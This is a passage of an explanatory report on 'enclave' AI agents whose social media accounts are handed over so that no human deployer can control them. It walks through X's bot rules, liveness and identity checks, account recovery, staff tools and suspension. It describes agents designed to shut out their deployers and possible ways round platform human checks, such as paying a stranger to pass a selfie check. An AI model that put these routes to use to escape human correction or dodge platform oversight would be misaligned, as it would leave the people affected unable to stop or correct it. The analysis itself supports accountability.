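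The label page is undated and still refers to an invitation to a test group, so it is probably old. It also attributes the requirement to the automation rules, but the April 2026 version of those rules doesn't mention labels or human-run accounts. That omission is weak evidence that X has dropped the requirement, because the developer guidelines list it among the conditions for every automated account that uses the API. The developer policy, which is part of the contract, separately requires an API-based bot to show clearly who is responsible for it.

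Builders of enclave agents often advertise that no human is behind the account. Taken literally, that would break X's rules. But they may mean only that no human can log in, which is compatible with X's requirement. Lena could connect the tide-table account to her own before the handover and write "Automated account, built by Lena" in its bio. Sailors would know whom to contact and X would know whom to hold responsible, but Lena still couldn't post from the tide-table account.

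It is less clear whether this arrangement satisfies X. The label page is written as if the person whose account is linked to the bot manages it, but Lena no longer does after the handover. X could reasonably object that naming somebody who can't correct mistakes defeats the purpose of having a contact. However, its published rules don't explicitly require the named person to have the password, and the guidelines call only for an association with a human-managed account.

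An assessor can check the bot's profile for a label and a named operator. X describes the connection between the bot and its operator as a public display and doesn't mention any power to post from the bot or reset its password, so the connection isn't evidence that the deployer kept access to the account. If the profile has no label or named operator, X has grounds to act against the account regardless of what the agent posted.

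### Why the handover itself breaks the rules

The published handovers have a more serious conflict with X's rules, and a label can't resolve it. Both TEE_HEE's program and Marlin's used a scripted browser to change the account's settings. In its automation rules, X forbids scripting its website and warns that doing so may lead to permanent suspension. In its developer guidelines, X states that browser automation results in a permanent ban.

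The builders had the program set the new password because Lena would know it if she typed it herself, and the handover would then achieve nothing. The program has to choose and enter the password without showing her, and check that the deployer's other routes into the account are closed. Because it does this through the settings pages on X's website, it is scripting the website.

A deployer could avoid the ban by giving the enclave only an access token, as the volunteers did in the magic show that Sun and colleagues describe. The program would then post through the API, as X's rules require. But the deployer would keep the password and could still control the account. No published handover appears to both follow X's rules and shut the deployer out.

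X could change this by agreeing to it. Its 2024 terms ban unofficial access except by people it has specifically allowed in a separate agreement. X could also add a handover function to its API. An assessor who is told that a handover complied with the rules should ask for evidence of such an agreement or function.

Without it, the handover breaches X's rules. TEE_HEE's builders published their code, and Marlin published a description of each step, so anyone who wants X to act can send it the links. The published material that lets a sceptic check the handover also gives X evidence that it was done by forbidden means.

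### Whether a holder may use software that the platform rejects

Some people would object that a platform should not stop an account holder from having a program log in and change her password, since she is allowed to do both herself. X already accepts other forms of delegation, such as a manager posting for a client or a user authorising an outside app. On this view, the ban on scripted browsers looks like a limit on which assistant she may choose, imposed by a company that would rather have everyone use its own tools.

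X's answer is that a user can allow a program to act in her name, but X decides how programs may connect to its servers because it owns them. X also has practical reasons for requiring the API. Through it, X can limit how fast a program works, see which app is responsible and cut that app off without closing the user's account. A program that imitates a person clicking through the website avoids these controls.

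Amazon's November 2025 lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about the same disagreement. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account at the customer's request. Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as the customer who sends it. Amazon argued that such software also needs Amazon's permission.

An enclave agent is a poor test case for the users' side, because the user in the Amazon dispute can stop the agent whenever she wants. X's automation rules require an outside app to get the user's express consent before acting automatically through her account, and to stop immediately when she asks. After the handover, Lena can no longer make that request. If the argument for delegation is that people should control their own accounts, it does little to support a program designed to take that control away. Lena could say that she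 freely chose to give it up, but X could answer that it never agreed to an account whose holder can't stop the agent.

A ruling for Perplexity could still help enclave builders by weakening the case against a program that uses a scripted browser during the handover, when the deployer is still in charge and has asked for it. But X could close the account afterwards on other grounds.

### Whether the account belongs to X

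X went further in the Alex Jones bankruptcy, where it claimed to own its users' accounts. If that is right, a deployer can't give an account to an agent, because she never owned the account.

The terms only partly support this. The November 2024 version reserves all rights in "the Services" to X and its licensors, except for content that users provide. Its definition of the services lists websites, apps, the API and much else, but not accounts, so X has to argue that an account is part of the services. Users keep the rights to their own posts, so a buyer of Jones's business could have claimed the text of every post he had published. But the followers and the right to keep posting under the same name are worth more, and those depend on X's records.

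Someone judging an agent's account rarely needs to settle who owns it. X reserves the right to suspend users and reclaim usernames without liability, so it can take the name back even if a court would call the account the deployer's property. Ownership matters much more to a deployer who wants to sell an agent together with its account. X might refuse to recognise the sale after the buyer has received the program, its wallet and the rights to its old posts.

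## Checking what proof of identity a platform can demand

Under X's contract, Lena is responsible for the tide-table account, but X can still lock it until someone proves that there is a person behind it. The check may range from a code sent by email to a request for a passport. A program in an enclave can pass the simplest checks by itself, but the stricter ones require a phone contract, a face or a government document, which a program doesn't have. For each check, an assessor needs to know what triggers it, what the user must supply, who keeps the result and what happens if nobody responds.

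### Codes and puzzles

X locks accounts that may have broken its rules or been compromised. According to an undated copy of X's *Help with locked or limited account*, the holder must confirm ownership by phone or email, or by solving a reCAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block software. The account stays locked until someone does so. X learns little new about the holder from these checks.

An agent that controls its own mailbox, as TEE_HEE's did, can get past an emailed code if the program's author wrote it to look for the message. Puzzles also do little to stop agents. *Ukraine can't bomb all the bad posts away*, an issue of the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day, says that autonomous AI now consistently beats puzzles, and links this to the spread of checks that need a human body.

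A phone code causes more trouble, because a handover normally deletes the phone number. Somebody would have to lend the agent a number, and if the platform saved it to the account, the lender would have a recovery route that the handover had removed. An assessor should therefore recheck the phone setting after every lock.

Google asks for proof when someone tries to use features that spammers tend to abuse. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* lists a texted code, a check of the user's phone or tablet, a selfie video, a government document, and a request to another Google account to vouch for the user, though Google doesn't offer every option to everyone. The texted code can go to a friend's phone. Google limits how many accounts each number can create, so it must keep some record of the numbers. A user who ignores the request can carry on without the extra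 features and may get them later anyway. An agent with a Gmail mailbox could probably ignore the request and still receive X's reset links.

### X's liveness checks

*Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines a liveness check as a test of whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person who is physically at the sensor. The check doesn't have to establish who that person is.

X published a help page on its liveness checks on 8 October 2026, according to a date Garbage Day found in the page's source code. The newsletter also says it has evidence that X was using such checks before then. MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness* (2026) quotes X as saying that "unusual or automated-looking activity" triggers a check. The user must then submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint checks, according to Hutchinson's *X adds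 liveness check to counter bots* (2026). X will soon also let users wave a hand at the camera.

With Touch ID, the phone compares the fingerprint with one it has stored and passes on only whether they matched, so X learns that somebody unlocked a device. A selfie video gives X a recording of a face. Anyone asked to record one for an agent should first find out how long X keeps it and whether X compares it with later recordings.

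An enclave agent that posts every thirty minutes looks automated. In February 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that if "a human is not tapping on the screen", X would probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, according to Mint's *Days after AI Spam warning, X rolls out automation detection measures*. He recommended that developers hold off on connecting bots, or use the official API if they couldn't wait. Going by that advice, the scripted handover is riskier for the account than the months of API posting that follow. The warning should also worry Lena. X wants each bot linked to a human-run account, so her own account would be the obvious one to count as "associated", though Bier didn't define the word.

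In April 2026, X also planned to lock accounts the first time they post about cryptocurrency. This would lock the account of an agent like those of Spore.fun when it first advertised a token, even if its builders had followed the bot rules.

X's systems also flag accounts run by people. In May 2026 Cubbins, a technology reporter, collected complaints from long-standing users whom X had stopped from posting because their activity looked automated. The message they received is over a decade old, but more people now seem to get it. Complaints can't show how often X gets this wrong, because satisfied users don't write about it and nobody outside X knows how many accounts it checks. Garbage Day also could not tell how well the liveness checks work. A flag from X is therefore weak evidence that an account is a bot.

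### Instagram's comparison with the profile

Instagram was asking users for video selfies by November 2021. Android Central's *Instagram uses video selfies to make sure you're not a bot* lists the triggers as liking many posts or following many accounts in a short time. Instagram promised at the time to delete the videos within 30 days, according to Firstpost's *Instagram reportedly asking users to submit video selfie for account verification*.

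Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, now also uses the videos to decide who owns an account. Meta says in *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* that it may ask for a video selfie or an identity document if it suspects a break-in or needs to confirm the true owner. If the user agrees to facial recognition, Meta's software converts the face into numbers and compares them with numbers made from the profile photos. A match usually takes about a minute. Otherwise Meta's staff may review the material, or Meta may ask for a different proof. Meta deletes the numerical face data after the comparison, whatever the result.

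This matters for an agent whose account began as somebody's ordinary account. Suppose Lena had opened the tide-table account on Instagram and posted a picture of herself. Even after a perfect handover, in which the program changed the password and email address, her face would still match that photo, and the attestation wouldn't show this. On Facebook the comparison includes previous profile photos, so replacing her portrait with a drawing wouldn't be enough. An assessor should check the whole profile and treat everyone pictured there as someone who may be able to recover the account.

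If an agent's profile shows a computer-generated face, no living person can match it. Its account would presumably go to manual review, where a staff member would ask who was behind it.

NerdTechy's *An identity verification request* says that Facebook keeps access restricted if nobody answers the request. NerdTechy is a how-to site, and its claim that Facebook offers no alternative to the video doesn't fit well with Meta's own description. The article also says that repeated reports from other users can trigger the request. If so, the harbour master might get a Facebook agent locked out without anybody at Meta deciding that its tide tables were wrong.

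### Reddit's labels and human checks

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a system for labelling automated accounts on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). From 31 March, accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an "App" label on their profiles, with a separate version for apps built on Reddit's developer platform. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) adds that Reddit notifies accounts it has identified as apps and asks developers to register any it has not identified, partly so that it can contact them.

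Reddit may require unlabelled accounts that behave like software to prove that a person is behind them. Jacobs reports in *Reddit cracks down on bots with new labels and human verification* that the signs include very fast posting and technical anomalies. ABP Live's *Your Reddit Account Could Get Flagged Soon* quotes Huffman's list of triggers as "including automation (hi, web agents)", so Reddit clearly had AI agents in mind.

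The lightest proof Reddit accepts is a passkey, a login key that a device stores and releases after a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. Reddit says a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something" and not which human, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Huffman had already called Face ID and Touch ID the "most lightweight" option in an interview covered by Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*. World ID, the iris-scanning scheme behind the AgentKit toolkit, is stronger, and government documents are the last option.

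Reddit prefers outside companies to run these checks and keep the result. It says it won't learn the user's real identity, and the outside company won't learn the user's Reddit name or activity. An account that fails may face restrictions. Reddit says the checks will be rare, but it has published no count of people it wrongly asked. It says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but that figure covers all kinds of spam and bots and doesn't count mistakes.

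Labelling an enclave agent as an agent is the honest choice, because nobody has to pretend to be the user of a registered agent. Reddit only needs to know a developer it can contact, and that developer could reply even after giving up every credential.

### Age checks required by law

Governments have added age and identity checks for reasons unrelated to bots. According to *What is Instagram?*, a guide by Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Australians under 16 should not have been able to use Instagram since 4 December 2025. Older users locked out by mistake can prove their age with a video selfie or a government document, which goes to Yoti, an outside company. Yoti's software estimates age from the face and sends Instagram the estimate. In an older help text, Instagram says that both companies then delete the image. Britain and some American states also require age or identity checks. Reddit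 says that British and Australian rules oblige it to use government documents, which it calls the "least preferred" method.

An agent has no age for a camera to estimate, and the laws concern the person using the account. Whether an agent faces an age check probably depends on where the platform thinks the user is. If the platform judges this from the internet connection, an agent in a London data centre could face a British check even if its deployer lives in Brazil.

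A person could pass the age check for the agent. If the outside company deletes the image and reports only an age, that person leaves almost no trace and gains no way into the account. The platform learns only that an adult was in front of a camera for a few seconds, not who runs the account, so an age check is poor evidence for or against a claim of autonomy. If nobody passes the check, the account can be lost as completely as after a failed bot check.

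### Government documents

A government document is the most serious of the usual demands because it carries a name. Google accepts a driving licence, passport or national identity card. It uses these documents, and selfie videos, to check that the user is real and hasn't broken its policies with another account. If it finds a violation on another account, the user has to win an appeal there before she can continue. So if Lena showed her passport for the agent's mailbox, any violation Google found on her own account would hold up the check.

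Meta encrypts the identity documents it receives, and both staff and software examine them. It may also involve outside companies, according to Instagram's *What happens to your ID after you send it to Meta*. X works with Au10tix, a company that checks identity documents, to verify users who want access to some features.

The company that supplies the agent's language model may also ask for proof of identity. The AI company Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it is introducing identity checks for a few uses of its Claude models, carried out by a firm called Persona. Users must supply government photo identification, and Anthropic allows several attempts before offering a help form. If the only person who could pass such a check were a deployer who had promised not to interfere, her agent might keep its X account but lose the model that writes its posts.

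A few platforms check identity at sign-up. Slowly, a small pen-pal app, may require a selfie, and nobody can finish registering without it, according to Slowly's *Why is selfie verification required during sign up*. An agent can't open an account on such a service unless a person supplies the selfie.

### If a person answers

Suppose X flags the tide-table account and asks for a selfie video. Lena is willing to record one, but the request appears inside an account she can't open. Google, for example, requires users to be signed in on a phone or tablet to record the selfies that unlock features. Unless the platform provides a link that works without logging in, the program would have to give Lena a session. She could then post from the account until the session ended, and perhaps longer if she used it to connect an app. The attestation from the day of the handover would not show that she had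 this access.

Depending on the check, the person who helps may also leave something behind that is useful to her later:

| How she answers | What the platform may keep | What she may be able to do later |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to her phone | Her number | Receive reset codes |
| Face ID, Touch ID or a passkey | Evidence that someone unlocked a device, perhaps a passkey | Log in, if the platform accepts that passkey for logins |
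| Selfie video | A recording of her face | Pass the next check, or regain the account |
| Government document | Her name and a record of the document | Tell support staff that the account is hers, with proof |

Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* describes how a user can save a video of her face as a way to sign in. If she is later locked out, Google compares a new video with the saved one and lets her back in if they match. Google doesn't say that videos recorded only to unlock features also work for signing in. But a deployer could have saved a sign-in video before the handover, so a program that takes over a Google account has to delete it along with the recovery phone and email. Google may hold the deleted video "for a little while as a security measure", so the assessor should allow for some days in which the deployer's face might still work.

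FACEIT, a competitive gaming platform, ties the account more firmly to the helper. It demands another face scan when its software detects something suspicious on an account that has already passed an identity check. FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck Guide* says the new scan must match the face data from the first check, and the user can't join a match queue in the meantime. The recheck is meant to stop people from buying accounts that somebody else has verified, according to FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ*.

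If X adopted the same rule, whoever recorded the first selfie for the tide-table account would have to record all the later ones. That person could stop the account by refusing to record the next one. Even if they never learned the password, the builders could no longer claim that no human had power over the account.

An agent with money in its wallet might pay a stranger to sit in front of the camera, but the stranger would gain the same power, and the public would know even less about who held it. The identity-check company Veriff (2026) announced a product in November that analyses the video and sound of a check for signs that somebody off camera is coaching the user. In its press release, the company claims more than 98 percent accuracy.

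According to Hutchinson, X's check is meant to make an account prove that a human manages it, but Lena doesn't manage the account after the handover. If she passes the check, X will conclude that a human runs the account while the builders tell their followers that nobody does, so either X or the followers will have been misled.

### If nobody answers

A locked account stays locked if no one passes the check. The claim that no human controls it then holds only in the useless sense that nobody, including the agent, can post from it. X can still open the account, delete it or give it to someone else. Followers can see that the account has gone quiet, but they can't tell from the profile whether the program crashed, the deployer switched it off or X locked the account until someone submits a selfie.

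When its account is locked, an agent that posts through the API might detect only that its posts fail, because the request for a selfie appears in the app or on the website. A careful builder would make the program publish these errors elsewhere, such as on its own website, so that outsiders learn about the lock.

Some builders may let an agent's account lapse when a platform insists on a human behind it, which is at least consistent if the agent is supposed to have none. An assessor can use the checks as a test. If an account keeps passing checks that only a person can pass, a person is behind it, at least during the checks, and the builders should say who.

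The lighter consequences make the test less conclusive. Google withholds a few features, and Reddit mentions restrictions but doesn't say it will close the account. An agent could keep using a restricted account for a long time, which would be little evidence of whether anyone was helping it.

### Whether vouching settles the conflict

A person could openly vouch for the agent without posing as its user. Platforms already let people vouch for other people. Instagram has let friends confirm the identity of a user who has lost access. When a check blocks an account from using some feature, Google lets another active account vouch for it, even one that belongs to the same person. If the account it vouched for later breaks Google's policies, Google may restrict the vouching account too.

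That penalty makes vouching valuable, because a person who can lose her own mailbox will think before she vouches. But vouching suits an enclave agent badly, because Lena would be risking her account on the conduct of a program that she cannot correct or switch off from inside the account. A sensible person would want some power over the agent before accepting that risk, and the handover exists to remove that power.

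World's AgentKit avoids part of the difficulty by letting an iris-verified person stand behind an agent anonymously. This could help a platform limit how many agents each person launches. But the harbour master would still have nobody to write to, and using AgentKit is inconsistent with a builder's claim that no human is behind the agent.

Veriff says that businesses must now confirm that an "authorized, accountable person is directing the AI agents" they deal with. Veriff has a product to sell, but its wording usefully combines two conditions. Lena is accountable for the tide-table agent and could prove it with her passport, but she isn't directing it, so she would fail the check if she answered honestly.

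A vouching scheme could accept this if it required only accountability and let the voucher withdraw. The platform would lock the agent's account if the voucher withdrew, and the voucher would never need the password. Lena could then stop the agent, but she couldn't post in its name or take the account back. The builders could still truthfully say that nobody can write the agent's posts for it. They would have to drop the claim that no human can stop it, but that claim was already false because of X's power over the account.

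## Finding out who can have an account recovered

Lena no longer has a password for the tide-table account, but she can still truthfully tell X that she has lost access to it. Most platforms have a recovery procedure for people who forget their passwords, change phones or are robbed. The software or staff handling the claim must use the company's records to work out who the rightful holder is, and after a handover those records tend to point to the deployer.

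### Why a handover looks like a theft

During a handover, somebody logs in from an unfamiliar machine, changes the password and email address, deletes the phone number and ends every session. A thief would do much the same. *My X Account @SolarEnergyMaps Was Hacked and Locked by an Authenticator App* (2025) describes how an attacker changed the account's email address and added an authenticator app, which generates login codes, so that the owner couldn't get back in.

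Companies encourage the previous holder of an account to object when its details change. X's *Help with my compromised account* lists a notice of account changes the user didn't make as one sign of a break-in. Google emails the old address when someone changes the address on an account, so a deployer who hands over a Google account may receive a warning about her own handover.

Lena also has better evidence than the agent. She opened the account, her earlier address and number may be in X's records, and she knows old passwords. The agent's program has the current password and mailbox, but so would a thief. The attestation would help the agent only if somebody sent it to X and X's staff were willing to read the code behind it. X's terms still make Lena the holder, so she can truthfully say the account is hers, and she would be lying only if she reported a break-in.

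### Making a claim at X

X's automatic recovery procedure is its password reset page, which sends a link to the account's email address or, if the account has a verified phone number, offers a code by text. After a proper handover, the link goes to the agent's mailbox and the account has no verified phone number.

X's *Help with email address access* also advises people who have forgotten their email address but are still logged in on X's phone app to change the address in the app's settings. If an old phone was left logged in after the handover, someone who has it could take over the account, unless X asks for the password before changing the address.

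If the reset page doesn't help, the user can write to X's staff. X asks for the username and the date she last had access, and replies to the email address associated with the account. *How to Recover a Compromised X Account (2025)*, a guide from the security company ChainPatrol, suggests attaching a government document, business cards or screenshots, but it is weak evidence of what X's staff accept. Lena might add receipts if she had paid for a subscription on the account, although X doesn't ask for payment records.

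X won't continue with a claim, deactivate the account or release the username if the user can access neither the account's mailbox nor its verified phone number. It makes an exception for a phone number that used to be on the account.

### Lena's claim on day 30

Suppose the program completes the handover on day 0 and deletes Lena's mobile number from the account along with everything else. By day 30 the agent has published a week of wrong tide tables, and Lena wants the account back.

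1. She enters the username on the reset page, and X sends the link to a mailbox that only the agent's program can open.
2. She enters her mobile number instead. X doesn't offer to text her, because the number is no longer on the account.
3. She files a support request, gives day 0 as the date of her last access, and verifies her mobile number on the form.
4. X's staff see that this number used to be on the account. X says they will review the request and "may re-add" the number so that she can get in.
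5. If they do, she returns to the reset page, receives a code by text and sets a new password.

She then has to replace the account's email address, or the program could request a reset link and take the account back. She also has to disconnect the app the agent posts through, which X lists as a separate step from changing the password. Until she does, the agent may keep posting with its access token, and followers would see no difference.

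Step 4 depends on X's staff. The owner of the solar energy account seems to have had a genuine claim but was still waiting for a first reply after ten days. One complaint can't show how often X ignores people, but it does show that a good claim may go unanswered. The builders still can't promise that Lena's claim would fail, because the staff could accept it.

If no phone number had ever been on the account, Lena could not recover it under X's published rules. Marlin tells outsiders that nobody can recover its account, but its list of guarantees doesn't rule out an earlier phone number. X's settings page would presumably look the same whether the number never existed or the program had deleted it, so a carefully written program would record what the page showed before deleting anything.

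### Making a claim at Google

A deployer who can reclaim the agent's mailbox can request a reset link for its X account and open it, without having to persuade X's staff. Lena might be able to reclaim the mailbox if, for example, it had been her own Gmail account for years before the handover.

Google's recovery page asks a series of questions. Google advises people to answer from a device, browser and place where they usually sign in, and to enter the last password they remember. An older password can help, though a recent one is better. Google may also ask for an address previously added to the account. Wrong guesses don't end the process, and people can try again if Google turns them down. Google doesn't publish how much each answer counts, but most of them reflect how long a person has used the account, and by day 30 the enclave has used it for only a month, while Lena has used it for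 years.

Lena's advantage is even greater in the first week. In *Set up recovery options*, Google warns that it may keep sending codes to old recovery details for seven days after a change. Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action* asks for a device or security key registered to the account for at least seven days. During that week, Lena's phone might still receive codes while the enclave can't yet pass Google's check. If TEE_HEE had used a Gmail mailbox, its builders might have had a way back in for most of the seven-day experiment.

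The program may not even be able to remove Lena's recovery details on day 0. If a sign-in looks unusual, as a first login from a data centre probably will, Google may withhold the option to change those details and suggest trying again from a familiar device, or from the same device a week later. Google also disables sign-in methods it finds suspicious, and deletes them if nobody confirms them within 30 days. If the program added its own recovery address on day 0 and ignored Google's warning, it could lose that address around the day Lena makes her claim.

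Two other routes are easy to miss during a handover:

- Google may send a verification code to the very mailbox that the person is trying to recover, according to Google's *Tips to complete account recovery steps*, because some people can still read it through another mail program or through forwarding. If Lena set up forwarding years ago and the program didn't remove it, the code would reach her.
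- A Google user can name recovery contacts, people who confirm a claim by picking the right number on their own device, as Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* explains. Lena's sister could still be one after the handover.

Google mainly protects the current holder by delaying the recovery request. The delay lasts from six hours to 30 days, depending on how risky the claim looks (*Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*), so Google might not settle the claim Lena makes on day 30 until day 60. In the meantime, Google alerts the holder through contact details such as the recovery phone and email, and the holder can deny the request. Google also cancels the request if the holder logs in successfully.

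An agent that logged in with its password every day should defeat each of Lena's claims. One that kept a single session open for months, or read its mail through a token, might not count as having logged in. If the handover deleted the recovery phone and email without adding new ones, Google would also have fewer places to send the alert. The builders have a sound reason for deleting them, but the agent then has to check the mailbox for warnings.

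If the claim fails, Google advises the user to create a replacement account. It doesn't refer them to a member of staff, so Lena would have nobody to persuade.

### Staff tools and the Twitter breach of 2020

X's staff can put a phone number back on an account without knowing its password. In July 2020, outsiders gained access to tools like the ones the staff use.

*Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020) summarises the findings of New York's financial regulator, which investigated the Twitter hack because several victims were cryptocurrency firms it supervised. The attackers phoned Twitter employees, claimed to work in the company's IT department, and sent them to an imitation login page. Four employees gave up their details this way, and the attackers typed the details into the real login page. Twitter's system then asked the employees to approve the login, and some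 did. The regulator found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and no chief information security officer.

According to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020), not all of the employees the attackers first targeted could use the account tools. The attackers used these employees' logins to learn how the company worked, then went after colleagues who had the tools. Of the 130 accounts the attackers targeted, they posted from 45 after resetting the passwords, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven. The hijacked accounts included those of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk.

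The attackers didn't need the account holders' passwords because the tools let them set new ones. Keeping the old passwords in an enclave would not have stopped them.

In response, Twitter stopped many accounts from posting or changing their passwords, and it locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. This would have included the account of any agent that had completed its handover that week.

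The breach is six years old, and Twitter has since restricted access to its tools and changed owners. But Twitter said its staff needed the tools to help users and review content, which any large platform has to do. An assessor should assume that a large platform has such tools unless it proves otherwise.

### When software handles the claim

Meta has since given part of this work to an AI support assistant, announced in December 2025 for people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts. Users could ask it for a password reset link. Meta admits in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, that a bug let people have the link sent to an email address unconnected to the account, so anyone who asked could reset someone else's password.

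Meta discovered this on 31 May 2026. According to Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, the attacks had begun around 17 April, and Meta notified 20,225 people. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that the number of victims may be smaller, because Meta's count may include owners who used the tool to recover their own accounts.

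An agent's Instagram account would have been as exposed as anyone else's, even with its password kept in an enclave, because attackers could reset the password. According to Meta, they still couldn't log in if the account holder had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from an app. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) had earlier reported researchers' claims that accounts with two-factor authentication were also taken over. Meta has the login records, but it also has a reason to prefer a lower count of victims.

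The published steps for the TEE_HEE and Marlin handovers don't include two-factor authentication. Adding it seems worthwhile, since a program inside the enclave can generate the secret used to produce the codes. It might keep a deployer out of the account, as the hijacker's authenticator app kept out the owner of the solar energy account for at least ten days. It wouldn't stop a platform whose staff can turn it off.

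Location checks protect an agent in an enclave less well than a person, because the agent's usual location is a data centre, where anyone can rent a machine. Meta had said in December that its systems recognised people's usual devices and familiar locations. According to Engadget, the attackers matched their targets' locations using VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from elsewhere.

Meta cancelled the outstanding reset links and made every affected account pass a security check before anyone could use it. If an attacker had already taken over an agent's account, the agent would have had to prove to Meta that it was the legitimate holder, which is difficult for the reasons described above.

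### The name @x

A platform can also take an account's name and let the user keep the account. When Twitter became X in July 2023, Gene Hwang had held the name @x since 2007. Hetzner (2023) reports in *Elon Musk swipes coveted @X handle from Twitter user* that the company took the name and offered him some merchandise and a meeting with executives. In an interview published by the radio station WVXU (2023), Hwang said he had received an email saying that the name was "property of X" and that the company would move him to a different account and keep his history.

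X didn't need Hwang's password or his agreement. It had a special interest in that name, and few agents will have one that X wants as much. But losing a username would be a security problem for an enclave agent like TEE_HEE, whose attestation identified its account by username. If X gave the name to someone else, the old attestation would still be valid and would appear to cover the new holder's posts. Builders can avoid this by also including in the attestation the number that X assigns to each account, which stays the same when the name changes.

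### What the mailbox host can do

Any company that hosts the agent's mailbox could use X's reset links itself, but hosts differ in what they let the deployer do.

Nous Research chose Cock.li for TEE_HEE so that a deployer couldn't recover the mailbox, which has no recovery options if the password is lost. Whoever runs Cock.li's servers could still replace the stored password or intercept a message as it arrives.

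The only way to recover a Tuta account is with its recovery phrase, which Marlin's program replaced with a new one. This works well for keeping a deployer out, because no support staff have to decide whether to believe her. But anyone who obtains the new phrase can take over the mailbox, and if the program loses both the phrase and the password, nobody can recover it.

Proton and Tuta also use end-to-end encryption, so they can't read the mail they store. Even if the host reset the password, the old messages would stay unreadable. That protection matters much less here than it does for private correspondence, because a takeover needs only one new message. X sends reset links as ordinary email, which the host receives in readable form and then encrypts. The host could copy the link on arrival, either by choice or under a court order.

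Encryption also doesn't stop a host from closing a mailbox. In August 2025, after a complaint from a cybersecurity agency, Proton disabled the accounts of journalists reporting on break-ins at South Korean government computer systems, according to The Intercept's article *Proton Mail Suspended Journalist Accounts at Request of Cybersecurity Agency*. One of the journalists appealed, and Proton's abuse team repeated that the accounts had broken its terms. Proton restored two accounts after a public outcry, and The Intercept found that neither the company nor its chief executive had explained why.

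If the same happened to an agent, its X account would keep working at first, but the agent would miss X's warnings and couldn't use a reset link if it lost its password. An agent is also less likely than a group of journalists to attract the publicity that got Proton to reconsider. If a host ever lets someone else register a closed address, that person will receive the reset links.

Sometimes the deployer is effectively the host. Google tells people who get their account through work or school to ask their administrator for help when they can't sign in. If the agent's email address belongs to the deployer's company, whoever administers the company's mail can probably set a new password, whatever the program did on day 0. An assessor can often tell from the address.

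### What the phone company can do

A phone company can move a number to a new SIM card, as in the attack on Jack Dorsey's account, and whoever has the card then receives the reset codes. Deleting the number during the handover stops the reset page from sending codes to it, but X's support desk may still put an earlier number back on the account. Lena's old number could therefore be used to recover the account for as long as X has a record of it. If she gives it up and the phone company assigns it to a new customer, that customer could in principle verify it on X's form. They would have to know which account it once belonged to, so the risk is small from a stranger but larger from someone who follows the agent and knows its history.

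The same applies to a number that somebody lent the agent to pass a phone check. The program can delete it minutes later, but X may still treat it as a number that belonged to the account. An assessor should ask what numbers the account has ever had and who holds each one now.

### What the domain registrar can do

Nous Research considered the alternative of having an agent run its own mail server. Such an agent depends on a domain name, the part of an email address after the @ sign. The registrar that sells the name usually also keeps the public record of which server receives its mail. The registrar's staff, or anyone who can log in to the registrar account, could change that record so that X's reset link goes to another machine and the agent never sees it.

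Domain names also need a holder who can be contacted. For endings such as .com, registrars are required by their contract with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, to verify the holder's email address or phone number. If nobody responds within fifteen days, the registrar must check the details by hand or suspend the name.

If the contact is Lena, she can pass this check, recover the registrar account and redirect the mail. If the contact is the agent's own mailbox on the same domain, she is shut out, but so is everyone else once a suspension stops the mail, because messages about the suspension would go to that mailbox. If the agent's program fails to pay the domain's renewal fee, a stranger can eventually register the domain and collect the reset links.

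The arrangement's one advantage over a hosted mailbox is that the record of which server receives a domain's mail is public, so followers can check it daily and warn others if it changes. They can't see a change made inside Cock.li or Tuta.

### Who could take over the account

Suppose the program closed every route it could see on day 0. These people and companies might still be able to take over the agent's X account or its name:

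| Who | Step | Would the agent notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Lena, if her phone number was ever on the account | X's staff re-add the number, and she resets the password by text | Only if it watches for X's notices or tries its password, since its token may go on working |
| Lena, if the mailbox used to be her Gmail account | She recovers the mailbox, then requests a reset link from X | Yes, if it checks for alerts during Google's delay, when it can still stop the claim |
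| A later holder of Lena's old number | The same request to X's staff | As for Lena's number |
| X's staff, or someone who has tricked them | They reset the password with a support tool | Probably only afterwards, when its password fails |
| X as a company | It gives the username to someone else | Yes, because its profile has a new name |
| The mailbox host | It copies a reset link as the message arrives | Perhaps, if it sees a reset message it didn't request |
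| The administrator of a company mailbox | They set a new mailbox password, then request a reset link | Yes, when it can no longer open its mail |
| The registrar, or whoever can log in to the registrar account | They redirect the domain's mail, then request a reset link | Only if it checks the domain's public record or notices that mail has stopped |

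## Suspending an account: procedure, appeals and how far it stops the agent

The harbour master wants the wrong tide tables taken down and no new ones posted. He doesn't want the account for himself, and he doesn't mind whether Lena ever gets back into it. X can restrict an account in several ways, some of which would leave the tables up.

### The measures, from mild to severe

The mildest measure is reduced reach, in which the account stays open but X shows its posts to fewer people. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Spore in the Wild*, a study of the Spore.fun agents, that X's authenticity policy allows this for bots the company considers manipulative. The agent's program probably wouldn't detect the change, because each post would still go through. Anyone who opened the profile could still see its posts, including any with incorrect information.

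A lock lasts until someone passes a check, so it can silence an account for as long as a ban would, even though nobody at X has decided that the account broke a rule.

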